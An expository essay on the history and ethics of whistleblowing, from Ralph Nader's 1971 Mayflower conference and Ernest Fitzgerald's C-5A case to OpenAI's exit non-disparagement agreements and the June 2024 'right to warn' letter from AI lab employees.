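# Nader's 1971 whistleblowing conference and the AI researchers' "right to warn"

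## The 1971 conference and the book that came out of it

A whistleblower is an insider who, in the public interest, discloses an organisation's illegal, dangerous or otherwise harmful conduct. On 30 January 1971 the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought a group of whistleblowers to the Mayflower Hotel in Washington, D.C., for a one-day Conference on Professional Responsibility. Nader, Petkas and Blackwell's *Whistle Blowing* (1972) reports on the conference. Nader argued that an employee who knows of a danger to the public owes loyalty to the public first, and that the law should protect employees who act on that loyalty.

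In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI, meaning the freedom to raise concerns about its risks without punishment. Their demand resembles the one Nader made half a century earlier, but the similarity alone does not show that it came from the conference.

### The day at the Mayflower

Nader made his name in 1965 with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about the dangers of American cars. The Harvard Crimson's *Nader Discusses Professional Role In Pollution Fight* reported that in April 1970 he told 500 dinner guests at an environmental conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that professionals had abdicated their responsibility to protest against corporate pollution. Nine months later, he put people who had spoken up on the platform at a conference in Washington.

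Four keynote speeches filled the morning, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Whistle Blowing* (1972), a review of the book. Nader spoke first, on the ethics of whistleblowing. Whistleblower Network News' *'An Unheard of Dream'* (2021) reprints a long extract from his speech. He observed that corporate employees are among the first to know about mercury in the waterways, badly designed cars or the hidden side effects of a drug, and "very often the last to speak out". He asked when an employee should put society's claim above the organisation's and tell outsiders. He proposed that employees first try the channels inside the organisation and, if the problem remains, have a right to "go public" that the law protects and the company expects.

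Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, then spoke about the obligations of federal employees and was drafting a bill to protect them. Robert Townsend, a businessman who had written the bestseller *Up the Organization*, discussed misconduct in companies. Arthur S. Miller, a law professor at George Washington University, gave the last keynote. Nader recalled in Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* that Miller described the protection whistleblowers lacked and then what the law ought to provide.

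In the afternoon, nine whistleblowers talked about their cases. Dr. Jacqueline Verrett, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration, spoke about cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners. Dr. A. Dale Console, who had left the drug company Squibb, spoke about exploitation by the drug industry. A. Ernest Fitzgerald had lost his job as a cost analyst for the Air Force. The book has chapters on several more people, including John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists who had warned about radiation, and a group of workers from Colt. Fifty years later, Nader told Whistleblower Network News that the audience was amazed to see the Defense Department, unions, corporations and universities "all in one room".

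Within months of the meeting, Larson (1971) wrote about it for computer engineers in *On Whistle Blowing*, a one-page piece in the magazine *Computer*. Larson reported that newspapers had covered the meeting widely and that Nader was due to make the same call to the Writers Guild of America in May.

Anyone who answered that call took a large risk. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1970s book on scientists and public policy by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, described how little protected a troublesome employee from dismissal. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company could treat its staff more or less as it liked unless a statute or a contract forbade it. American lawyers call this default at-will employment. Unions had won some rights for blue-collar workers, but few industrial scientists or engineers had even basic safeguards, and the contracts they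 did have often contained terms meant to discourage independent action. Such terms could still apply after an employee left. Du Pont, the chemical company, warned its retirees that it could cancel their pensions for "any activity harmful to the interest of the company".

Primack and von Hippel cited Fitzgerald's case as evidence that government employees were no safer, despite the protections of the Constitution and the civil service rules.

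### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

Fitzgerald was an industrial engineer from Alabama who had taken a $10,000 pay cut in 1965 to look for savings at the Pentagon. On 13 November 1968 he testified to a congressional subcommittee about the C-5A, a military transport plane built by Lockheed. Reports had the price of 120 aircraft rising from $3 billion to nearly $5 billion, and Proxmire asked him whether the overrun really came to $2 billion. Fitzgerald began with the answer his superiors had approved. Then, as POGO's *A Tribute to Pentagon Whistleblower Ernie Fitzgerald* tells it, he dropped the script and said that the senator's figure "could be approximately right". (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that grew out of work Fitzgerald had encouraged.)

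What followed is unusually well documented because the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982). Less than two months after the testimony, Air Force staff had written a memorandum listing three ways to remove Fitzgerald. One was a "reduction in force", a layoff that eliminates the post itself. The Air Force announced the layoff in November 1969, citing economy, and Fitzgerald lost his job on 5 January 1970. About sixty members of Congress signed a letter of protest. President Nixon at first asked his staff to find Fitzgerald another job, but budget officials resisted, and on 20 January the White House aide Alexander Butterfield advised against it. Butterfield wrote that Fitzgerald was a first-rate cost expert but scored very low on loyalty, and "loyalty is the name of the game". He recommended that they "let him bleed, for a while at least".

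On the same day, Fitzgerald complained to the Civil Service Commission, which heard federal employees' appeals, alleging retaliation (dismissal or any other punishment for speaking out). He still had not had a hearing when he appeared at the Mayflower a year later. The first hearing, in May 1971, was closed to the public, and he had to sue to get an open one.

The ruling came in September 1973, after more than 4,000 pages of testimony. The examiner found that the Air Force had used economy as a pretext and had abolished the job for reasons "purely personal to" Fitzgerald, which the layoff rules did not allow. He recommended reinstatement, and the Commission ordered back pay, which POGO puts at $80,000. The victory was narrower than Fitzgerald's admirers tend to report. *Advice and Dissent* says he won because memos that surfaced in the Watergate investigation let him prove "what everyone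 knew". But the examiner ruled against him on the central charge, holding that the evidence did not show retaliation for his testimony. The layoff rules he won under had nothing to do with whistleblowing. His post lay outside the ordinary civil service rules, and he could invoke the layoff procedures only because he was a veteran.

The Air Force then offered him a job he did not consider equal to his old one. He sued again, and a settlement returned him to his former position on 21 June 1982, more than twelve years after he had lost it. Three days later the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a former president cannot be held liable for damages for his official acts. Nixon had already paid Fitzgerald $142,000 under an agreement with him, and the ruling meant he did not have to pay another $28,000.

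The evidence that Nixon personally ordered the dismissal is less clear than retellings suggest. He claimed responsibility at a news conference in January 1973, and on a White House tape from the same day, quoted by POGO, he complained that Fitzgerald had objected to the overruns "in public". But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that when his aide John Ehrlichman corrected him on the details, Nixon concluded he had been thinking of a different case. His press office withdrew the claim the next day.

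### The book

Grossman, a New York publisher, released *Whistle Blowing*, edited by Nader and colleagues, in September 1972. The hardback had 302 pages and cost $6.95, and Bantam published a paperback the same year. The first of the book's four parts contains the keynotes, including Nader's "An Anatomy of Whistle Blowing". The second covers the cases one by one and ends with a chapter on whistleblowers "beyond the headlines". The third covers remedies, with a chapter each for the corporation, the government and the law. The fourth gives practical advice for people thinking of speaking out. An appendix contains Proxmire's draft bill.

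The proposals were mostly codes of ethics, employee bills of rights, and legislation. The Kirkus reviewer noted that most participants doubted anyone could or should reduce the decision to blow the whistle to a system, but they still wanted general guidelines.

Nader defined whistleblowing broadly enough to cover lawful conduct, which matters for what came later because many dangers break no law. On a visit to Japan two weeks before the conference, he described a whistleblower as "anyone in any organization" who has "drawn a line in his own mind" past which responsibility to society comes first. This definition, which does not mention crime, appeared in a *New York Times* report of 17 January 1971. The etymological entry *whistleblower / blow the whistle on* (2021) reproduces the report. In the keynote he set the duty to society against any "illegal, negligent or unjust policy or activity",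 so illegality is only one of three grounds. His later formula in Scientific American covers corrupt, illegal and fraudulent activities as well as ones that are simply "harmful".

Nader's idea of whistleblowing therefore includes exposing harmful conduct that is legal. It had to be that broad to cover the people he invited, such as Fitzgerald, who told Congress about an overrun and some engineering trouble and did not need to allege a crime for his disclosure to matter. But so broad a definition leaves individuals to draw the line by their own conscience, and a court or an employer cannot easily use it to decide which disclosures deserve protection.

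### An older word, turned round

The word "whistleblower" was in use long before the early 1970s, when Nader is often said to have coined it. The earliest example in Merriam-Webster's *'Whistleblower'* dates from 1849, when the word meant a person who blows a whistle. By the 1890s English newspapers were using it for football referees. The sense of "informer" was in print by 1906, when a man denying that he had been drunk in a Philadelphia hotel complained of the "pea shooter and whistle-blower" who was going round the state maligning him.

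For decades "whistleblower" was mostly an insult. The linguist Ben Zimmer collected examples in *A Whistlestop Tour of Whistleblowers*, including what a sportswriter wrote in 1936 about a wrestling promoter who had told the public that the matches were fake: "Jake is a whistle-blower, which is unforgivable." In 1960 a rival union leader described Jimmy Hoffa, the head of the Teamsters, as a "notorious fink and whistle blower".

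Zimmer credits Nader with rehabilitating the word "whistleblower" through a series of speeches on professional responsibility. Nader chose it because he thought it would be much easier to make respectable than "rat" or "snitch", according to Michigan Public's *The literal and figurative whistleblowers* (2019). He kept the word out of the conference's name, but it became the title of the published proceedings.

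The term "whistle blower" was probably losing its hostile sense before Nader took it up. In 1967 a Pittsburgh newspaper approvingly called Congressman Wright Patman a "whistle blower" on abuses by charitable foundations. On 5 January 1970, the day Fitzgerald left the Air Force, an upstate New York paper ran a wire story about him under the heading "Whistle Blower", an example Popik reports in *Whistleblower*. Neither use was hostile. Nader gave the term a settled favourable meaning and an argument to go with it.

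### How much the conference started

Nader told Whistleblower Network News in 2021 that the 1971 conference "started the whole whistleblowing movement" and was "decisively" the first whistleblower conference in the United States. In Scientific American he called it a watershed after which "much began to change", and listed the statutes and support groups that followed. These did come after the conference, but that does not show that the conference caused them.

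The legal scholar Robert Vaughn, who worked on one of Nader's teams in the 1970s and is hardly hostile to him, gives a different history in *The Successes and Failures of Whistleblower Laws* (2012). He set out to explain why Congress passed the first major whistleblower law, a provision of the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. According to a 2013 review in The Whistle, the newsletter of Whistleblowers Australia, Vaughn argues that Americans had long treated speaking out against a superior as close to treachery, and that this attitude had to weaken first. Civil rights protesters showed that people could defy authority honourably. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed instructions to give what they took to be dangerous electric shocks, made obedience itself look alarming. Fitzgerald became a famous example of a whistleblower. Vaughn treats Watergate, the scandal that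 drove Nixon from office in 1974, as the trigger for the Act.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nader was talking about a movement and Vaughn about a statute. Still, the dates favour Vaughn even on the movement. Fitzgerald testified more than two years before the Mayflower meeting, and members of Congress were defending him in 1969. People outside Nader's circle were also writing about whistleblowing. Purdy (2019), in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, counts three major books on the subject in 1972: Nader's, Fitzgerald's *The High Priests of Waste*, and *Blowing the Whistle* by Charles Peters and Taylor Branch. The Kirkus reviewer thought the proposals in Peters and Branch's book were similar to those from the conference. In the 2021 interview, Nader said the support of conservatives angry about government waste, which he had never expected, had "really" strengthened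 whistleblowing.

A more modest version of his claim is easier to defend. Before January 1971 there were separate scandals about a cargo plane, a sweetener and radiation, each with its own experts and enemies. The conference treated them as examples of the same act, gave that act a respectable name, and set out demands that an employee in any industry could make.

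## Why speaking out was called a professional duty, and what critics answered

The demands for legal protection made at the Mayflower were based on the moral claim that professionals who know of a serious danger to the public are wrong to keep quiet. Nader argued for this claim in his keynote and in the introduction to *Whistle Blowing*.

### Nader's argument

Nader started from his observation that employees learn of hazards first. He added, in the extract in Whistleblower Network News, that employees are also the first to see how to prevent them.

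Reformers had hoped that regulation, competition, lawsuits and public opinion would keep companies and government agencies in check. Nader thought they had paid too little attention to how much these outside checks depend on people inside the organisation being free to talk. A regulator cannot act on a test result it has never seen. For example, Bionetics Research Laboratories found evidence that 2,4,5-T, a herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, caused birth defects, but the findings stayed hidden for three years. Scientists in industry and government knew about them during that time, and none spoke up.

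Society needs insiders to speak, and Nader appealed to citizenship to argue that they also have a duty to do so. He held that people remain citizens at work, and that citizens owe more to one another than to an employer's harmful policy. Professional standing strengthens the obligation. Nader later wrote in Scientific American that the principles of any profession are independence, scholarly pursuits and commitment to public service. An engineer who is not allowed to contradict a manager about safety has little independence and can do little for the public.

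At some point, then, silence becomes wrong, but Nader did not say exactly where. His argument also leaves a gap, because even if somebody ought to speak, it does not follow that a particular chemist with a mortgage must give up her job to do it. Nader's answer was to make speaking out less risky. He wanted employees to have due process inside their organisations and at least some of the rights, such as free speech, that they already had against the state. In the book's introduction he complained that dissent had become so restricted that "common candor requires uncommon courage". He also expected protection to improve behaviour before anyone blew a whistle, because managers who knew their staff could speak would take more care. He called this "creative insecurity".

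He limited his proposal to protecting "the responsible whistle blower", who would try internal channels first. The book also gave readers questions to ask themselves before acting. They were to ask whether their knowledge was complete and accurate, which public interests were harmed by the practice they objected to, how far they could take the matter inside, and whether going outside would break a rule or staying silent would break a law or an ethical duty. The remaining questions were about tactics: whether to act openly, anonymously or after resigning, what reaction to expect, and what the disclosure could achieve. Philosophers later turned several of these questions into formal conditions.

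### What the codes asked for

Nader could point out that the professions had already accepted much of this on paper. An appendix to the book reprinted several codes of ethics. Under the January 1971 code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers were to have proper regard for public safety, health and welfare. If a non-technical authority overruled an engineer's judgement, the engineer had to point out the consequences clearly. Engineers also had to "notify the proper authority" of any conditions they observed that endangered public safety and health.

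The Chemist's Creed, approved by the American Chemical Society in 1965, was vaguer. It made chemists responsible for discouraging practices "inimical to the public interest or welfare" and, jointly with other citizens, for how society used scientific discoveries. It did not specify whom a chemist should inform, or when. Even the phrase "proper authority" in the engineers' code could mean a vice-president or a government inspector. Nader, writing in Scientific American, took the engineers' code to mean outside authorities once an engineer found no recourse inside.

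Codes had little force because employers, not the societies that wrote the codes, paid salaries. Most scientists and engineers had families to support and no assurance of finding a comparable job quickly. In 1971, Louis McIntire, a chemist at Du Pont, and Marion McIntire published *Scientists and Engineers: The Professionals Who Are Not*, a novel about a chemist at the fictional Logan Chemical Company. Du Pont fired Louis McIntire after the book came out.

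### Is it disloyal?

James Roche, the chairman of General Motors, attacked the idea in a 1971 speech. He said that enemies of business were encouraging employees to be disloyal, and he regarded "professional responsibility" as another label for that disloyalty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *James M. Roche, 97; Former Chairman of General Motors*, a Senate committee had called him to testify when it was investigating car safety and charges that the company had tried to smear Nader. That history may explain Roche's hostility, but it doesn't show that his objection was wrong.

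The objection had some basis in law. American common law implies a duty of loyalty in employment, which *Employee's Duty of Loyalty* describes as a general obligation to further the employer's interests. Finkin distinguishes three ways an employee's interests can conflict with this duty: the employee may do business that harms the employer, give the job less than it is due because of a personal obligation, or object to the employer's conduct on political, ethical or religious grounds. Roche spoke as if whistleblowers were like employees who work for a competitor. But the whistleblowers Nader had in mind objected on grounds of conscience, and they usually lost money by acting on their objections.

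Philosophers have answered the charge of disloyalty in incompatible ways. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, accepts that whistleblowers breach a real loyalty. She sees whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation against particular people, each with its own obligations. Dissenters must get their facts right and judge the public interest carefully. Because they are breaching a loyalty, they should first look for ways to fix the problem that would damage that loyalty less. Because they are accusing someone, they owe that person fairness and should examine their own motives.

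Ronald Duska replied that a company is not the kind of thing to which people owe loyalty, according to a teaching summary from Oxford University Press. He thought loyalty belonged in relationships where people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a return, whereas a company employs people to make money. Robert Larmer, a philosopher at the University of New Brunswick, argued instead that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty. He held that being loyal to someone means acting in that person's real interests, which do not include getting away with a wrong.

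Larmer's view is attractive when a warning saves a company from disaster. It is harder to accept when the company would have profited from the hazard without suffering any harm from it, unless "real interests" already means moral ones. Duska's view answers Roche most directly, but it doesn't make loyalty a reason to try internal channels first. Bok's demand for accuracy gives a different reason to try them, since a manager may know something that the worried engineer does not. Nader's own limits on whistleblowing fit Bok's account best. He ranked loyalty to the public above loyalty to the employer, but still gave the employer the first chance to fix the problem.

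### Ruin, and what the societies could do about it

Computer engineers raised a more practical objection. A 1971 page on the conference in *Computer*, a magazine published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), expressed the fear that whistleblowing would ruin the engineer who tried it and bring the profession into disrepute. The magazine's index credits the page to Larson, the editor of its forum, but Stephen Unger, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, credited it to David Hartmann.

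Unger replied in the magazine in 1972. He did not dispute the danger to the individual, but he thought professional societies should defend members who acted responsibly, and so "lessen the need for heroes". His model was the American Association of University Professors, which sets standards for how universities treat their staff, investigates apparent violations, and in extreme cases publicly censures the institution. Censure does not restore anyone's job, but it makes a dismissal damaging to the university's reputation. A society that investigates before taking a side can also decline weak cases, which partly answers Hartmann's worry about disrepute.

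Nader made a similar appeal to the American Physical Society in April 1973. He suggested "The Determinants of Professional Slavery" as a better title for his talk, *Physics Today* reported in *No protection for outspoken scientists, says Nader* (1973). He knew that scientists disliked the idea of joining a union, as blue-collar workers had done, so he asked their societies to defend members who spoke out, on or off the job. He doubted they would do so readily, because he considered the societies "indentured" to the industries around them. He also wanted them to create careers outside industry, perhaps by charging every member a fee. Many of the scientists qualified to testify as experts earned their living from employers with an interest in the case.

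By that September, the American Chemical Society had done more than Nader's description of the societies suggested. Its president, Alan Nixon, told a conference in Alta, Utah, that the society had set up a committee to write model employment contracts and investigate members' grievances, with a legal aid fund to back the committee's findings. The society also planned an annual report on the employment practices of the 900 leading employers of chemists, including complaints against them. This was close to what Unger had asked for. In 1974 a forum within the American Physical Society created the Leo Szilard Award to recognize public interest science.

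In 1972 the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had taken their worries about its automatic train controls to a member of its board. The engineers sued, and in 1975 the IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied obligation to protect the public, so an employer should not be able to dismiss an engineer for honouring it. The engineers settled before a court could decide the point. The brief showed that a society could give a code some legal weight, but it came three years after the engineers had lost their jobs. Although a society can pay for a lawyer or embarrass an employer, it cannot make the employer take anyone back.

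### When silence becomes wrong

Nader had said that there was a point at which an employee must speak. The philosopher Richard De George tried to locate it while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Going public about a product's safety is morally permitted if:

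1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employees have told their superiors about their concerns;
3. their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

For it to be an obligation, De George added two more conditions:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong;
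5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Under De George's rule, an engineer who is right about a deadly defect and has told everyone up to the board may go public, but has no duty to do so if the proof is in files the engineer cannot access. The rule therefore does not require people to sacrifice their careers for nothing. Awkwardly, a company can also reduce its employees' duty to expose it by hiding its records well or having enough influence to withstand bad publicity. Later versions require less certainty. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering* requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm, and adds the condition "at reasonable cost".

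The case of Jacqueline Verrett, one of the Mayflower speakers, shows how the test works. At the Food and Drug Administration, she had injected cyclamate sweeteners into chicken eggs and found deformed embryos. She described the results on television in early October 1969, and later that month the government announced that it would take the sweeteners off the general market.

De George wrote about corporations, but his conditions also apply to a government agency. Birth defects are a serious harm, and Americans were consuming large quantities of cyclamates in diet drinks. Verrett's findings were known inside the agency, but it is less clear whether she had pursued them all the way to its head, as De George would require. If she had, he would permit her to speak.

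It is harder to show that Verrett had a duty to speak out. An impartial observer could accept all her documented evidence about chickens and still doubt what it implied for pregnant women, who drink the sweetener rather than having it injected. The quick ban does not prove that publicity would work, either, because officials based it on another study, in which rats had developed bladder tumours. Later reviews did not confirm that cyclamates cause cancer in people. On De George's test, Verrett probably had a right to speak out but no duty to do so. Nader's argument is more demanding because it does not make the duty depend on likely success.

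The philosopher Michael Davis thought it was a mistake to base the duty on preventing harm at all. In 1996 he set out three problems for theories like De George's. They treat whistleblowing as a modest act of help to strangers, although the helper often loses a career. They require a serious harm, although many people blow the whistle on wrongs that injure nobody. And they require a good chance of preventing the harm, although whistleblowers often fail.

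Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly had opposed the January 1986 launch, which killed seven astronauts. His later testimony to the presidential commission could not save them. Davis bases the duty to testify on complicity, arguing that employees should reveal a serious moral wrong when they are justified in believing that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, he would have helped his company leave a false record of the disaster.

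Defenders of the older theory reply that its conditions were offered as sufficient to justify whistleblowing, not as necessary, so a justified case that fails them does not contradict the theory. They also accuse Davis of misreading his examples, including *Challenger*. Even if the conditions are only sufficient, the theory still does not explain Boisjoly's testimony. Davis's own theory, which bases the duty on complicity, does not apply to an accountant who stumbles on a colleague's falsified crash tests and whose work has no part in them, though Nader's appeal to citizenship does.

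Engineers hesitated to make the duty as broad as Nader wanted. In 1982 the NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer at a defence contractor who had objected to excessive costs and delays. Although nobody's safety was at stake, the board held that the code still applied, because large public expenditures affect public welfare. But it warned that an engineer who blew the whistle might well lose his job. It left the decision to his conscience, holding that he had an ethical right to keep objecting but no ethical obligation to do so. By that standard, Fitzgerald's testimony about the C-5A's cost would have been admirable but not required.

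### Whether the duty reaches AI researchers

AI researchers need no licence and belong to no compulsory professional body. This sets them apart from doctors more than from engineers, because American licensing laws exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers. Nader would not have excused AI researchers for lacking a licence. He told Whistleblower Network News that people who "take their conscience to work" and practise it are professionals for that reason alone. In Scientific American, he listed AI among the new unregulated fields where industry was pushing engineers into "indentured status".

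The philosophers' tests give a less definite answer. A researcher who helps train a dangerous model easily fits Davis's account, because her own work contributes to the danger. De George's requirement of documented evidence is harder to meet when the feared harm comes from a system that nobody has built yet. A researcher might be free to speak about such a risk long before she was obliged to, and the 2024 letter asked only for the right to speak.

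Computing does have a written duty to report risks. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. The code obliges computing professionals to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". It says that if their leaders do not act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", but it cautions that capricious or misguided reports can also do harm. The code is more explicit than the Chemist's Creed and, like Nader, it puts internal channels first.

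The ACM can investigate complaints under the code and expel a member who breaks it. It has no authority over researchers who never joined, and a member it expelled could keep working at an AI company.

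## What silenced AI employees, and what their 2024 letter asked for

The ACM's professional code obliges members to report risks. But until May 2024, a member who left OpenAI was very probably bound by a contract that forbade her to criticise the company, and she stood to lose money if she broke it.

### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The main term was a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and it lasted for life. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so a promise like this matters mostly for criticism that is true or a matter of opinion. Employees also promised not to do anything else that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation, and they were personally liable, without limit,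 if they did. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox on 17 May 2024, found that they could not even mention the agreement. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," she wrote, in a passage reproduced on the blog of Willison, a software developer. (An NDA is a nondisclosure agreement.)

A company normally pays for a promise of this kind, perhaps with a few months' severance, and an employee who turns the offer down is no worse off than before. OpenAI's exit papers instead put departing employees' vested equity at risk, meaning the shares or share rights they had already earned. Equity made up much of their pay, and from 2019, people who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose what had vested.

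Vox obtained papers that gave two departing employees only seven days to decide whether to sign. When one former employee found a lawyer and refused, OpenAI changed its threat, saying it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales where staff could turn their equity into cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so his equity would have been worth little to him if he could never sell it through these offers.

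The ban on mentioning the agreement kept its other terms secret too. When OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from his promise not to criticise the company, he noticed that he still did not seem free to say he had ever made one. He explained in a comment, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), that he had to email the company for permission.

Du Pont had earlier made a similar threat, warning retirees that they could lose their pensions, which are also pay for work already done, if they harmed the company's interests. Nader and his colleagues quoted the warning in their 1972 book. Its wording was about as broad as OpenAI's, and neither company made an exception for speaking about a danger to the public. Both threats also applied to people who had left, so resigning before speaking out gave no protection. But Nader's group could print Du Pont's warning,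 while OpenAI's terms stayed out of public view for years because the people who knew them had promised to keep quiet.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop advanced AI responsibly. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity if he did not sign. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and counts Kokotajlo among its campaign members. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical and could not sign.

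He had no particular accusation in mind. "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet," he wrote on LessWrong. His refusal gave him only limited freedom to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could give his opinion of OpenAI and discuss public facts about it, but he could not reveal what he had learned inside.

Kokotajlo confirmed on 11 May that he had given up the equity, and Piper's first report came out six days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he did know. They included papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the company holding the equity and let it cancel a leaver's share. Altman approved the clause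 by signing the papers, though he may not have read it.

OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity. It is unclear how many others benefited. AIWI counts five people who have publicly disclosed their release and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Piper, who had been in touch with about half a dozen people before their release, was confident that OpenAI had retracted the contract widely. In some of the emails, though, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, so it could still enforce it later.

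Beth Barnes, one of those who had signed, doubted that the non-disparagement term mattered much. Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at the AI evaluation group METR, could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought researchers were kept quiet more by confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a lab can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and their own wish to be neutral experts. She pointed out that a confidentiality agreement already rules out any criticism based on inside knowledge, so a non-disparagement term adds something only when the criticism rests on public information. If she is right, the most important restriction, confidentiality, remained after OpenAI dropped the most shocking one, non-disparagement, in May.

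### The letter of 4 June 2024

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised a group to ask for more. Thirteen people signed their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on AI companies to commit to four principles. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the signatories, plus one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

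Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign the letter by name. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about but did not want the letter to single out OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signatories argued, the public has to rely largely on current and former employees to hold them to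 account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise their concerns only with the companies, which may be the ones failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower protection is little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had left OpenAI, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Commercial pressure might leave the team carrying out the plan too little time to do the work properly. The company would then have broken a public commitment but perhaps no law, and an employee who noticed would have nobody outside the company to tell.

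The signatories asked companies to promise the following:

1. **No ban on criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Every company would have to give up the threat OpenAI had just withdrawn. The wording seems broad enough to stop a company shutting critics out of share sales as well.
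2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. A hotline run by the company for its own managers would not be enough, and employees would need some way to verify that the process really kept them anonymous.
3. **A culture of open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns with the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Confidentiality would then cover how a model works, say, but not an engineer's opinion that its safety tests were too rushed.
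4. **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** A company would not punish someone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories agreed that nobody should release more than necessary, and that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

### The letter beside the 1972 proposals

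Nader had told the Mayflower audience that corporate employees are among the first to know about a hazard. Signatories of the 2024 letter started from almost the same observation. In a further statement on OpenAI that August, which referred back to the letter, they wrote that if a developer did something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know". Both Nader and the signatories also wanted whistleblowing to cover dangers that break no law. But the signatories limited themselves to "risk-related concerns", while Nader's whistleblowers could also expose waste or injustice.

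Nader argued that employees have a duty to the public and need legal protection to carry it out. The signatories instead claimed a right against their companies, and nothing in the four principles obliges anyone to use it. Kokotajlo came closer to Nader in his own statement that day, writing that "We owe it to the public" to do better. Colleagues can agree on a right more easily than on a duty, because they don't have to decide who did wrong by staying silent.

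Nader wanted employees to try internal channels before going to the public. The signatories accepted a similar order only if the company first created an adequate anonymous process. That process would also reach regulators and an independent organisation from the start, so an employee could contact outsiders without trying internal channels first. The weakness is that the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and an employee and a company could easily disagree.

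The signatories were more careful than Nader about confidential information. The long extract from his keynote that Whistleblower Network News reprinted contains no rule about it, and the book's checklist left readers to consider whether going outside their organization would break one. The letter has separate terms for opinions, trade secrets and confidential facts about risks, perhaps because its signatories worked with material that rivals and foreign governments would want.

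Nader and the signatories differed most over who had to act. "The law must be changed," Nader said in 1971. The signatories asked AI companies for voluntary commitments, although they did not think all of those companies could be relied on even to share information voluntarily. A promise could come faster than a statute, and the public could hold a company to it, but the company could also withdraw it.

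The letter does not name Nader. Its signatories acknowledged that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", and Hilton wrote that they were following many others "in this space". He mentioned the Signals Network and the Tech Worker Handbook, two resources for whistleblowers in today's technology industry. Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. These remarks point to a more recent tradition among technology workers. The similar wording about who is first to know does not prove that anyone had read Nader, because people who think about hazards inside large organisations can arrive at it on their own.

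### An objection from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he argued that leaks from a leading AI lab could themselves be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought it would have been enough to ask for the freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

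He also worried about trust. By his account, labs had long let staff talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe on the condition that they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers no longer honored that condition, he feared, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose influence over the decisions they cared about.

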